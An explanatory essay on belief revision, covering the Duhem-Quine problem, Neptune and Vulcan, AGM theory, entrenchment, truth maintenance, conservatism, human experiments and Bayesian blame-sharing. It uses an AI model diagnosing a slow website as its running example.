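# When conflicting evidence should overturn a whole explanation: belief revision in reasoners and AI systems

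## What does it mean to give up an explanation rather than repair a claim?

Belief revision is how a reasoner changes its beliefs when it learns something that conflicts with them. Logicians, statisticians and philosophers of science study it, and it has become a practical question for AI systems, which now diagnose faults and carry out long tasks based on a single account of what is going on. When contrary evidence arrives, a reasoner can correct one claim and keep the rest of its account, or it can give up the whole account. Either response can be a mistake, even though it removes the conflict.

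Suppose a company asks an AI assistant why its website is slow. The assistant sees that visits have grown and answers that traffic is overloading the servers. That answer is an explanation, a hypothesis that accounts for many observations at once. It accounts for the slow pages, the complaints, and the fact that both began in a busy month. It then turns out that the pages are also slow at 4 a.m., that only logged-in users have the problem, and that doubling the server capacity doesn't improve anything.

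None of these facts contradicts the overload explanation by itself. Overload implies fast pages at 4 a.m. only if few people visit at night and nothing else keeps the servers busy. Auxiliary claims are further assumptions like these, which a reasoner needs to derive a prediction from an explanation. An anomaly is an observation that the explanation and its auxiliary claims together made unlikely or ruled out. The assistant can accommodate each of its three anomalies with a patch, which keeps the explanation and either changes one auxiliary claim or records one exception.

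| Anomaly | Auxiliary claim behind the failed prediction | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pages are slow at 4 a.m. | Only visitors put load on the servers | A backup runs at night |
| Only logged-in users have slow pages | All pages cost the servers about the same work | Pages for logged-in users are heavier |
| Doubling capacity does not help | The new servers are taking traffic | The new servers are not yet in use |

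Each patch is plausible, and an engineer who heard only one would probably accept it. But a rival explanation of the same observations needs no patches: someone has misconfigured the login service, so every request from a logged-in user waits for a slow identity check. This would happen at any hour, it would not affect visitors who have not logged in, and adding web servers would not shorten the wait. Replacing overload with the login fault, or just reopening the choice between them, is whole-explanation revision. How far three patches should lower the assistant's confidence in overload depends on probabilities, but there is a more basic difficulty to address before calculating them.

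### What a failed prediction refutes

It is natural to think that a false prediction refutes the hypothesis behind it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, written in the first years of the twentieth century, argued that in physics it almost never does. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic. If a hypothesis h implied an observation O with no outside help, the refutation would be clean:

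If h, then O. Not O. Therefore not h.

Gillies thinks that a few hypotheses in physics do work this way. Kepler's first law puts each planet on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and enough observed positions off any such ellipse would falsify it. Newton's theory is different. It consists of three laws of motion and the law of gravity, and those four laws (call them T) imply nothing observable about the solar system until an astronomer adds a set of auxiliary claims A: that only gravity acts on the planets, that the Sun is far heavier than they are, and so on. The argument then becomes:

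If T and A, then O. Not O. Therefore not (T and A).

Slow pages at 4 a.m. show only that at least one of these claims is false: overload makes the pages slow, few people visit at night, and there is no other load. As far as logic goes, the assistant can drop any of the three.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine its wheels one by one, but a doctor has to infer where an illness lies from symptoms of the whole body. Duhem's main example was Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied, together with its auxiliary claims, that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. The astronomer François Arago took this to refute the particle hypothesis. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted the system of Newtonian optics as a whole without showing which part was wrong,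 and that physicists could have built another particle optics that agreed with the measurement if they had cared to make the effort.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951) extended the point from physics to all belief. On his view, experience tests our beliefs together, as one connected body, and "any statement can be held true come what may" if the believer changes enough elsewhere. Someone determined to believe in the brick houses on Elm Street can walk down the street, see none, and claim to be hallucinating. By the same reasoning, any statement can be revised, even a law of logic. Quine observed that people choose among the possible changes by conservatism, disturbing as little as they can, and by a preference for simplicity. In the website case, conservatism favours the patch when each anomaly is considered alone, but simplicity favours the login service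 explanation when all three are considered together.

Quine argued that several revisions would each restore consistency, but he did not claim that they are all equally reasonable. Some sociologists of science have concluded that if evidence does not settle what to give up, then interests and politics must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports the philosopher Larry Laudan's reply that such conclusions rest on confusing the first claim with the second, which is much stronger. The first claim is enough to create a problem for the assistant, because consistency alone will never force it to give up the overload explanation.

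### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers once met this problem twice within a few decades, in nearly the same form, and the right answer was different each time.

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, though others had recorded it 17 times before and taken it for a star. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reports that no single orbit fitted both the older observations and those made since the discovery. The gap between predicted and observed positions grew until the turn of the century, shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830 and by the 1840s was larger than ever. The predictions depended on Newton's theory and the auxiliary claim that there were seven planets. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory but revised the claim, and calculated where an eighth planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune about one degree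 from the predicted place.

The other anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory allows. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) recounts that in 1845 Le Verrier predicted a moment in Mercury's passage across the Sun to within 18 seconds, while the standard Berlin tables were off by 77. When the discrepancy persisted, he made the repair that had worked before, and in 1859 proposed an unseen body, or a belt of them, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier announced the planet Vulcan in January 1860. He forecast further crossings, and when they did not occur, he adjusted the orbit and forecast again. Observers were still looking for Vulcan during eclipses in 1908 and found nothing.

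The excess that all this was meant to explain is less than an eightieth of a degree per century. Gillies gives Simon Newcomb's 1898 value as 41.24 seconds of arc per century, with an uncertainty of 2.09. In 1915 Einstein proposed general relativity as a replacement for Newton's theory of gravity, and it implied an advance of 42.89 seconds per century without a new planet.

The Uranus and Mercury cases differ in what happened after astronomers proposed an unseen planet to save Newton's theory. Both proposals had new implications that observers could check, but Neptune passed the check, while Vulcan failed it and then needed patches of its own. An astronomer in 1859 could not have worked out which response was right from the anomalies alone. The size of the discrepancy didn't help, since such a small one ended up counting against the most successful theory in physics. Past success was, if anything,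 misleading, because the discovery of Neptune had made Vulcan seem likely. Newton's theory was already false in 1846, yet keeping it was still the right response to the Uranus anomaly.

Duhem gave a partial answer to the question of when to stop repairing a theory. He imagined one physicist who protects a theory by adding corrections and another who overturns its foundations, and he held that both are logically permissible. Choosing between them takes good sense. It can be hasty to wreck a large and harmonious theory when a small correction would do, but also childish to keep propping up "the worm-eaten columns of a building tottering in every part". The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light for years by adding one hypothesis after another, and gave it up after Foucault's result. Logic did not require him to, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have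 shown a lack of good sense.

This seems right as a description of how such disputes end, but it offers little guidance because, as Duhem admitted, good sense becomes clear to everyone only late in a dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Neptune and Vulcan as evidence that good sense is of little help. Duhem's own career is not encouraging either. Gillies notes that Duhem violently rejected Einstein's theory of relativity in a 1915 wartime booklet on the defects of German science.

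### Four readings of an anomaly

A reasoner facing an anomaly has more than two options, because the anomaly can have several causes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, built a small artificial world that distinguishes four of them. A learner sees positions numbered 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1, and starts by assuming that the labels follow a threshold rule: 0 below some position, 1 from there upwards. An anomaly is an observation that breaks this rule.

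- **Noise.** Every label has an 8% chance of flipping at random. The same position will probably look normal next time, and the learner should ignore the deviation.
- **A real exception.** One position has its own label for reasons that concern nothing else. The learner should record it and keep the rule.
- **A change that the explanation can absorb.** The threshold has moved. The labels still follow a threshold rule, and the learner needs only to estimate the new value.
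- **A wrong explanation.** The true rule is an interval, in which the labels return to 0 above some upper end. No threshold produces that pattern, and the learner has to consider a richer kind of rule.

The same readings fit the website. The slow page at 4 a.m. could be a measuring error or the result of a backup that ran only that night. The company may have gained customers in another time zone, in which case overload is still the explanation and only the hours have changed. Or the login service could be slowing the page.

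Astronomers tried all four on Uranus. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled the tables of its motion, suspected that the old observations were inaccurate (the noise reading), though *John Couch Adams* (2020), a biographical article on the English mathematician who also worked on the problem, reports that Bouvard favoured an outer planet. Others proposed a one-off event, a comet striking Uranus around the time of its discovery. A resisting medium, a massive moon or an unseen planet would each have kept Newton's theory and added something new to the solar system. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, was open to the idea that gravity works differently so far from the Sun. Krajnović explains how astronomers narrowed the options. Newer observations soon departed from the tables too, so errors in the old ones could not be the cause. The orbit kept changing, which a single collision would not explain. Neither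 the medium nor the moon fitted the data, which covered more than a century. Le Verrier never seriously considered a different law of gravity, and in this case he did not need to.

Later evidence eliminated these readings, as it typically does. Readings that agree about everything observed so far can disagree about the next observation. In one sequence that Li and colleagues analyse, a threshold at position 4 fits all sixteen observations except two, both at position 15, and the learner has never seen position 16. Adding an exception at 15 would fit all the observations, and so would an interval that ends at 14. An exact calculation gives the interval reading a probability of 0.71 and the exception reading 0.21. Observing position 16 would help separate them, since the exception reading implies a 1 there and the interval reading a 0. The assistant could run a similar test by serving a logged-in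 user a very light page, which should load quickly if heavy pages are the problem but be as slow as the rest if the login check is.

### Four steps in noticing

People often ask whether a system "noticed" that the evidence counted against its explanation. "Noticed" can mean four different things, and a reasoner can do one but fail at the next.

The assistant first has to register the anomaly by recognizing that its explanation did not lead it to expect slowness at 4 a.m. It then has to attribute the anomaly to the right cause, and it can mistakenly settle on the backup. Next, it has to decide to revise its explanation. It may suspect the login service, and even mention it, but still recommend more servers. Finally, it has to propagate the change by revising the beliefs that depend on the one it changed. If the login service is the cause, the order for new hardware is a waste of money and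 the forecast that pages will speed up after the busy season is wrong. Quine argued that re-evaluating one statement means re-evaluating others because they are logically connected. An ideal reasoner would do this automatically, but an actual one has to do further work.

Registering a surprising result and attributing it to a fault in the explanation are separate steps. Li and colleagues point out that one extreme observation can be very surprising and yet be poor evidence that the explanation is wrong, while small deviations that recur across related cases can add up to strong evidence even if none is striking. A reasoner that reacts only to surprise will therefore overreact to flukes and miss slow trends. Deciding is also a separate step. In tests on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the same researchers found predictions that shifted after failures and decisions that did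 not. The evidence about AI systems can be sorted by these four steps, and an experiment that checks only whether a system mentions a contrary result measures the first, registering.

A language model's early explanation also affects what it writes later, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it, including its own. The assistant may diagnose overload in its second sentence, based on the first few facts. That sentence then becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and in the human writing that such models learn from, the text after a diagnosis mostly builds on it. The model can still retract the diagnosis later, but the original normally stays in the text, along with any plans and calculations that relied on it, and all of this remains part of the input.

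## Which beliefs should go when new evidence contradicts them?

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a reasoner can choose in an orderly way which beliefs to give up. The theory, known as AGM after their initials, is still the core of the logic of belief revision, and researchers have also built it into AI agents that debate. Its guiding idea is minimal change, which means that a reasoner should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. In the slow website example, this principle is not a reason to patch the explanation, though it may sound like one.

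### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents what a reasoner believes as a set of sentences K that is closed under logical consequence, which means that K already contains everything that follows from it. Nobody's actual beliefs are like this. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what a person is committed to believing. Cn(A) stands for everything that follows from a set of sentences A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out three operations on K:

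- Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, together with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Revision combines contraction and expansion. To revise a set of beliefs K by a new sentence p, the reasoner contracts K by ¬p and then expands the result by p. This is the Levi identity, K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. When the assistant learns that pages are slow at 4 a.m., it first withdraws enough beliefs that "pages are fast at 4 a.m." no longer follows, and then adds the observation.

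Six basic postulates govern contraction and six govern revision.

| Postulate | Contraction | Revision | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | p ∉ K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth | p ∈ K ∗ p | The reasoner really drops p, or really accepts it |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Neither operation adds more than expansion would |
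| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | Without a conflict, the reasoner gives up nothing |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | If p and q are equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Rewording the input makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | | Putting p back restores every belief lost with it |
| Consistency | | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | The reasoner never ends up contradicting itself over a consistent input |

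Two supplementary postulates for revision together imply that if q is compatible with K ∗ p, then revising K by "p and q" gives the same result as revising K by p and then adding q.

Success for revision, one of two basic postulates that critics have singled out, requires the reasoner to accept every input, so the reasoner can't treat an anomaly as noise. Later theories relax this requirement. In semi-revision, the reasoner adds the new sentence and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some older belief. Makinson's screened revision goes further by letting the reasoner declare a core of beliefs that no input can remove.

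Recovery can wrongly restore beliefs that have lost their support. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. If a reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery requires her to believe in both the son and the daughter again, though her only source for them was the novel.

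Contraction is the step in which the reasoner must choose which beliefs to give up. AGM starts from the remainders, which are the subsets of K that do not imply p but would imply it if the reasoner put back any other belief from K. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the reasoner keeps only the beliefs they share. If it picks one remainder that keeps overload and one that drops it, the reasoner suspends judgement about overload, which is the formal counterpart of reopening the choice between rivals. AGM's central theorem is that the operations built this way are exactly those that satisfy the six contraction postulates, so the postulates place almost no limit on which remainders count as best.

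### The website as a belief base

A full belief set is too large to write down, so for worked examples logicians often use a belief base, a list of the beliefs a reasoner holds in their own right, without all their consequences. The assistant's base has five entries:

- o: Overload is making the pages slow.
- v: Few people visit at night.
- b: Only visitors put load on the servers.
- w: All pages cost the servers about the same work.
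- n: The new servers are taking traffic.

The assistant also holds three conditionals, which it treats as beyond doubt. If o, v and b are true, pages are fast at 4 a.m. If o and w are true, people who have not logged in get slow pages too. If o and n are true, doubling the capacity speeds the pages up.

After only the first anomaly, the assistant can give up o, v or b. Each option removes one belief, so minimal change does not favour any of them.

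After all three anomalies, the assistant has three conflicts to remove, one among o, v and b, one between o and w, and one between o and n. It has to give up at least one belief from each. There are again exactly three minimal ways to do so:

1. Give up o.
2. Give up v, w and n.
3. Give up b, w and n.

If the conditionals were also open to doubt, there would be thirteen options instead of three. All three are minimal in AGM's sense, because restoring any one of the abandoned beliefs would bring back a contradiction. If "minimal" meant the smallest number of beliefs, giving up the explanation would be the better choice, at one belief against three. But that is a poor reason to give it up, because the count depends on how the assistant happens to write down its beliefs. If it had stored b, w and n as a single sentence, the count would be one against one.

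Timing also affects which beliefs go. If the anomalies arrive on different days and the assistant revises after each one, each revision is a choice between giving up one belief and giving up another. An assistant that picks the patch each time reaches the third option without ever comparing it with the first. If it gives up overload only on the last day, b and w do not return to the base, even though it dropped them only to protect overload.

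### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed to settle the choice with a ranking. Entrenchment orders beliefs by how unwilling the reasoner is to give them up, and p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q. The ranking has to satisfy five postulates:

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q, because nobody can give up q and keep p.
- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q), because giving up one part is enough to give up the whole.
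- Minimality: as long as K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ranking.
- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

Unless p is a logical truth, a belief q survives contraction by p exactly when p < (p ∨ q). Dominance and Conjunctiveness make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weakest member. So when evidence rules out a conjunction, the reasoner gives up its weakest member and any others tied with it.

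After the 4 a.m. observation, the assistant can no longer believe o, v and b together. It keeps overload if at least one of v and b ranks below it. After all three anomalies, overload can be true only if all three patches are true, so the assistant must choose between overload and the claim that at least one patch is false, and it keeps whichever ranks higher. An engineer might readily accept any single patch but refuse to accept all three. An entrenchment ranking can represent that attitude by placing "at least one patch is false" above overload and each auxiliary claim below it. The postulates also allow the opposite ranking, so the decision between patching and replacing depends on a ranking that the theory does not supply.

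In 1988, the logician Adam Grove recast the theory in terms of possible situations. In his version, the reasoner moves to the situations that fit the new evidence and are closest to what it believed before. Grove proved that this is equivalent to revising by entrenchment, and the reasoner still has to supply the measure of closeness, just as it had to supply the entrenchment ranking.

Gärdenfors said that a reasoner should keep the beliefs with the most explanatory power, so laws of nature should generally outrank single facts. By that rule, Newton's theory outranks the claim that there are seven planets, which was the right order for Uranus. It also outranks the claim that nothing orbits inside Mercury's orbit, which led astronomers to propose Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. In the website example, the rule favors keeping the overload explanation, which accounts for several observations,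 over auxiliary claims that account for little by themselves.

The login fault might have even more explanatory power, but the assistant does not yet believe in it, and Minimality gives everything the reasoner does not believe the same lowest rank. Entrenchment therefore cannot compare overload with a rival explanation. Giving up the belief in overload would not lead the assistant to believe the rival either. By the Levi identity, everything it believes after a revision follows from the observation and the old beliefs it kept, so it will conclude that the login service is at fault only if it already believed that the cause was either that or overload.

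### Revising by the best explanation

A different school starts with the search for an explanation, called abduction. In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Maurice Pagnucco proposed that a reasoner should look for something that would explain new information before accepting it, and then adopt the explanation along with the information. The assistant would ask what could make pages slow at 4 a.m. before deciding which belief to remove, which could lead it to consider the login service.

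Marcelo Falappa, Gabriele Kern-Isberner and Guillermo Simari developed a version in 2002 for inputs that come with supporting reasons. Falappa, García and Simari apply it to software agents in *Belief Dynamics and Defeasible Argumentation in Rational Agents*. The agent adds the new claim and its reasons to the base, finds every minimal set of sentences that contradict each other, and removes at least one sentence from each set. Suppose the base contains p and "if p then r", and the input consists of p, q, and "if p and q then not r". These four sentences form a single conflict. The agent can resolve it by removing p, q or either rule, so it may reject part of the input.

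Falappa and colleagues also proposed turning discarded rules into defaults, which an agent applies whenever it has no stronger argument to the contrary. For example, an agent that believes all metals are solid and learns that mercury is liquid can keep the rule as a default. This suits cases in which the anomaly is a real exception.

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, drop the requirement of minimal change. In their example, Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie does not have insomnia, because he has a coping strategy, and worried people with coping strategies may sleep well. Alice adds Bob's explanation to her beliefs. She may then remove any set of beliefs, however large, as long as the rest are consistent and still imply that Charlie does not have insomnia. For instance, she may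 abandon her rule about worried people, even though it is her reason for thinking that Diana has insomnia.

Bob's explanation gives Alice a reason to ask whether Diana has a coping strategy too, which a purely minimal change to her beliefs about Charlie would not have done. But nothing Bob said implies that Diana sleeps well. Qualifying the rule would fit his explanation better than abandoning it, but the operator permits both without ranking them. Boutilier and Becher (1993) make such a ranking explicit. They define explanation by what a reasoner would come to believe if it accepted some claim, given an ordering of situations by plausibility. The same ordering determines which explanations the reasoner prefers.

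So both schools need a ranking from outside their theories. The explanatory school at least ranks the right things, because it compares overload and its three patches, as one package, with a login fault that needs no patches. Entrenchment ranks only beliefs that the assistant already holds. The explanatory school also explains why the assistant should sometimes drop a belief that it could consistently keep. A website can have two faults, so an assistant that is willing to qualify its conditionals could accept the login fault and still blame overload. But once the login fault accounts for the slow pages, there is nothing left for overload to explain. However, the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be false, as the Vulcan hypothesis was.

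### Keeping a record of reasons

Two people with the same beliefs can be right to revise them differently if those beliefs rest on different grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her to vote against it.

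In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a program, which he called a truth maintenance system, that records one or more justifications for each belief. A justification lists other beliefs that must be "in", meaning currently accepted, and can also list beliefs that must be "out", meaning not currently accepted. A belief is in as long as at least one of its justifications holds. When the last one fails, the program marks the belief as out, then checks every belief whose justifications list it, and continues until nothing more changes.

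Suppose the assistant keeps such a record, and it lists overload as a reason for three conclusions: the hardware recommendation, the forecast for after the busy season, and the existence of a nightly backup, which the assistant inferred only because overload was supposed to explain the slow pages at 4 a.m. If the assistant drops overload, it also drops all three, unless an engineer has independently seen the backup on the schedule, in which case it keeps that belief. It still believes that visits have grown, since that rests on the traffic log. It also restores its assumption that only visitors load the servers, which it had made because nothing suggested otherwise. This fixes the problem with revising the belief base day by day, where b was never recovered.

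When the record contains a contradiction, the program follows the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one. Tracing reduces the number of assumptions that could be false, often by a great deal, but the record does not determine which one is. Language models keep no comparable record, so researchers have had to test whether a model withdraws the conclusions that depended on a belief it has abandoned.

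### The case for conservatism

If people had to give up every belief once they lost their reasons for it, they would have to give up most of what they know. Someone who learned years ago that E = mc² may have forgotten all the evidence for it, but it would be strange to conclude that they should stop believing it. Epistemic conservatism is the view that holding a belief gives a person some justification for continuing to hold it. It explains why this person may keep believing the equation, and why people may trust their memories without being able to prove them accurate.

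There are also practical arguments for keeping an existing explanation. Reopening a settled question takes time and attention, and other plans depend on the answer. A reasoner that abandoned its explanation at every anomaly would rarely keep one long enough to discover what it implies. If astronomers had dropped Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, nobody would have calculated where to look for Neptune.

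The obvious objection to conservatism is that believing something is not evidence for it. The philosopher Richard Foley argued that conservatism would make a belief rational even for someone who has better reasons to reject it. Richard Feldman gave the example of Detective Jones, who has equally good evidence against two suspects, Lefty and Righty, and knows that one of them did it. If Jones heard the evidence against Lefty first and came to believe Lefty did it, conservatism seems to let him keep that belief after he hears the evidence against Righty, even though the order in which he heard the evidence has no bearing on who did it.

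Kevin McCain's version of conservatism avoids both problems. On his account, a coherent belief stays justified until something defeats it. Having better reasons against the belief than for it defeats it, which answers Foley. Having equally good reasons on both sides also defeats it if the belief's denial fits the person's other beliefs at least as well, so Jones should suspend judgement.

This seems to be the strongest form of the view, but it protects an explanation less than its name suggests. The assistant can reasonably keep the overload explanation after one anomaly if nobody has proposed an alternative. Once the login fault has equal support and fits the rest of the evidence equally well, the assistant no longer has reason to favor overload, no matter how long it has believed it.

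### What people do with contradictions

William James wrote in 1907 that people stretch their old beliefs just enough to admit a new fact. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with short everyday scenarios (*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, 2025). In one scenario, participants read that worried people find it difficult to concentrate and that Alice was worried. They then read that Alice had no difficulty concentrating.

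In the first experiment, 62 people explained nine such contradictions in their own words. Of the answers the researchers could classify, 83% implied changing the general rule (some worried people can concentrate) and 17% the particular fact (Alice was not worried). In the second, 60 people received an explanation, such as that people with coping strategies may still concentrate, from a source described as trustworthy. They then said which beliefs they would keep, alter or discard, and 86% of the classified revisions counted as non-minimal. A third experiment, with 60 people, split each rule into specific cases so that the researchers could count changes. In 67% of the classified responses, participants changed more than consistency required. When one change was enough, they made an average of 2.14 in the simpler scenarios and 2.87 in the more complex ones. When two were enough, they made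 an average of 3.81.

The first two results are weaker evidence about minimal change than they seem. Vasileiou and colleagues counted a change to a rule as non-minimal because a rule carries more information than a fact, but they acknowledge that the standard theory of base revision allows changing either. The third experiment is a fairer test, though its explanations had implications beyond the contradictions they explained. In one scenario, orange juice fails to give Tom energy, and the explanation mentions metabolic disorders. If Tom has one, cola should not give him energy either. A participant who draws that conclusion changes two rules, which is close to the average number. People may just have been working out what an explanation implied, as a reasoner should.

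Experiments at University College London appear to show the opposite tendency. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, repeated a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and added two scenarios. Participants read a psychologist's sketch of Tom W., a tidy, self-centred student with little sympathy for others, and were warned that the tests behind it were of uncertain validity. They guessed what he went on to study. They then learned that he was training to teach children with disabilities, and wrote a theory connecting this with the sketch.

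The researchers counted an answer as belief updating if it attributed the conflict to an error in the original report. Among the 119 participants analyzed, 37% of answers did so overall, but only 8% did for the Tom W. scenario, compared with 42% for a scenario about social relations and 60% for one about physical events. (The article's discussion puts the figure below 20% across all domains, which contradicts its results.) About 52% of all answers instead added an auxiliary claim, for example that Tom had a hard time growing up and wants to help others. In a second experiment, 29 people read pairs of conflicting reports from sources of varying credibility and added auxiliary claims in 27% of cases. The share was highest, at 38%, when a weak source came first and a strong one second, even though the first report would have been easiest to discard in that case. This may be chance, since there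 were so few participants and the statistical analysis found no effect of credibility.

One set of experiments seems to show people revising too much and the other too little, largely because the researchers classified answers differently. "The match was wet" counts as a non-minimal revision in the first set, because it limits the rule that struck matches light. In the second set, a similar remark would count as an auxiliary claim that protects the original belief. In both, people mostly supplied a circumstance that made the conflict understandable, which is usually a patch. The London instructions also encouraged this by asking for a theory relating the report to the outcome. Neither result shows that people readily replace whole explanations.

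Supplying such a circumstance can make the inconsistency it explains harder to notice later. In five studies reported in *Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012), people found inconsistencies harder to detect after explaining them. If this carries over to longer inquiries, it would help explain why people do not count successive patches as mounting evidence against a belief. Someone who has attributed the slow pages at 4 a.m. to a backup may no longer count them against overload when the second anomaly arrives.

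These findings matter for any system that has to predict what its users will believe after hearing bad news, and they are good evidence against the idea that people naturally make minimal changes to their beliefs. They don't establish how people ought to revise their beliefs. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) found that people judging explanations of an inconsistency rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone. The combination can't be more probable, because the cause is present whenever both are. The same preference for a complete story may explain some of the revisions in the later experiments. But adding an auxiliary claim can be rational, as the psychologist Samuel Gershman has argued, so the London participants were not necessarily making a mistake.

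No answer can turn out to be true or false, because the scenarios contain no fact about why the match failed or how Tom W. came to teaching. Judging a revision would require knowing how plausible each explanation was before the surprising evidence appeared, and how likely each explanation made that evidence.

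## When is a local repair the better answer?

Bayes' theorem determines how much an anomaly should lower confidence in an explanation and in each of its auxiliary claims. The result often favors a local repair. But the theorem also shows that a series of repairs, each reasonable when considered alone, can leave an explanation that nobody should believe.

### How Bayes' theorem divides the blame

Let T be an explanation, A an auxiliary claim, and E an anomaly that T and A together ruled out. P(T) is the probability of T before the reasoner learns E, and P(T | E) is its probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1.

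P(T | E) / P(¬T | E) = [P(E | T) / P(E | ¬T)] × [P(T) / P(¬T)]

The first fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if T is true than if T is false. Since T and A cannot both be true once E has happened, T can account for E only if A is false. Suppose also that T and A were independent beforehand, meaning that learning about one would not have changed the probability of the other. Then:

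P(E | T) = P(¬A) × P(E | T and ¬A)

A patch can weaken an explanation, depending on how probable the observation was under its rivals. If there is a 20% chance that a backup runs at night, and a backup would certainly slow the website down, then the probability of slow pages at 4 a.m. under the overload explanation was 0.2. If the probability was also 0.2 under the rivals, the Bayes factor is 1 and overload loses no support. If it was 0.8 under the rivals, the Bayes factor for overload is 1/4.

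The theorem applies in the same way to an explanation and an auxiliary claim, so swapping T and A in these formulas gives the new probability of the auxiliary claim. One anomaly can lower the probability of both.

### The moon that sped up

The best-known worked example comes from the philosopher Jon Dorling, who published it in 1979. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) restates it more simply. Astronomers had found that the moon was gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied the observed rate, and his colleagues took this as a triumph. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected version contradicted the data. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary claim that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter.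 If friction from the tides slows the Earth, days become longer, and the moon seems to move farther in each one.

Dorling argued that giving a theory credit for a success and then excusing its failure, though it looks like dogmatism, was rational given what a typical astronomer of the time believed. He gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary claim a probability of 0.6. Most rival theories of gravity explained the moon's acceleration no better than Newton's did. Dorling estimated that the rivals that could explain it without a change in the Earth's rotation deserved only 1/50 of the probability an astronomer gave to all the rivals together. If the Earth's rotation was changing, the result was equally likely whichever theory of gravity was true.

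| Newton's theory | Auxiliary claim | Probability before | Relative probability of the result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all four. The probability of Newton's theory drops from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary claim drops from 0.6 to 0.003. The precision of the measurement has no effect, because it multiplies every row by the same amount.

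Dorling then varied the starting values. The first three rows below are his, and the last two apply his formulas to a case in which every rival predicted the result.

| Theory before | Auxiliary claim before | Share of rivals that predicted the result | Theory after | Auxiliary claim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1/50 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.067 |
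| 0.9 | 0.6 | All | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | All | 0.08 | 0.91 |

The evidence does not always count most against the claim that started out least probable. In the second and third rows, the auxiliary claim starts out more probable than the theory, yet the evidence counts mostly against the auxiliary claim. Dorling concluded that the decisive factor is how badly the rivals do, but the last two rows only partly support this. When the auxiliary claim starts at 0.99, better rivals reduce the theory's probability from 0.75 to 0.08. When it starts at 0.6, as in his original example, the theory keeps most of its probability even with better rivals, because the auxiliary claim was already doubtful.

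Dorling contrasts the moon case with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. By his account, nearly every rival theory implied that living standards would rise, so blaming an auxiliary claim could not save Marx's theory from a severe loss of credibility.

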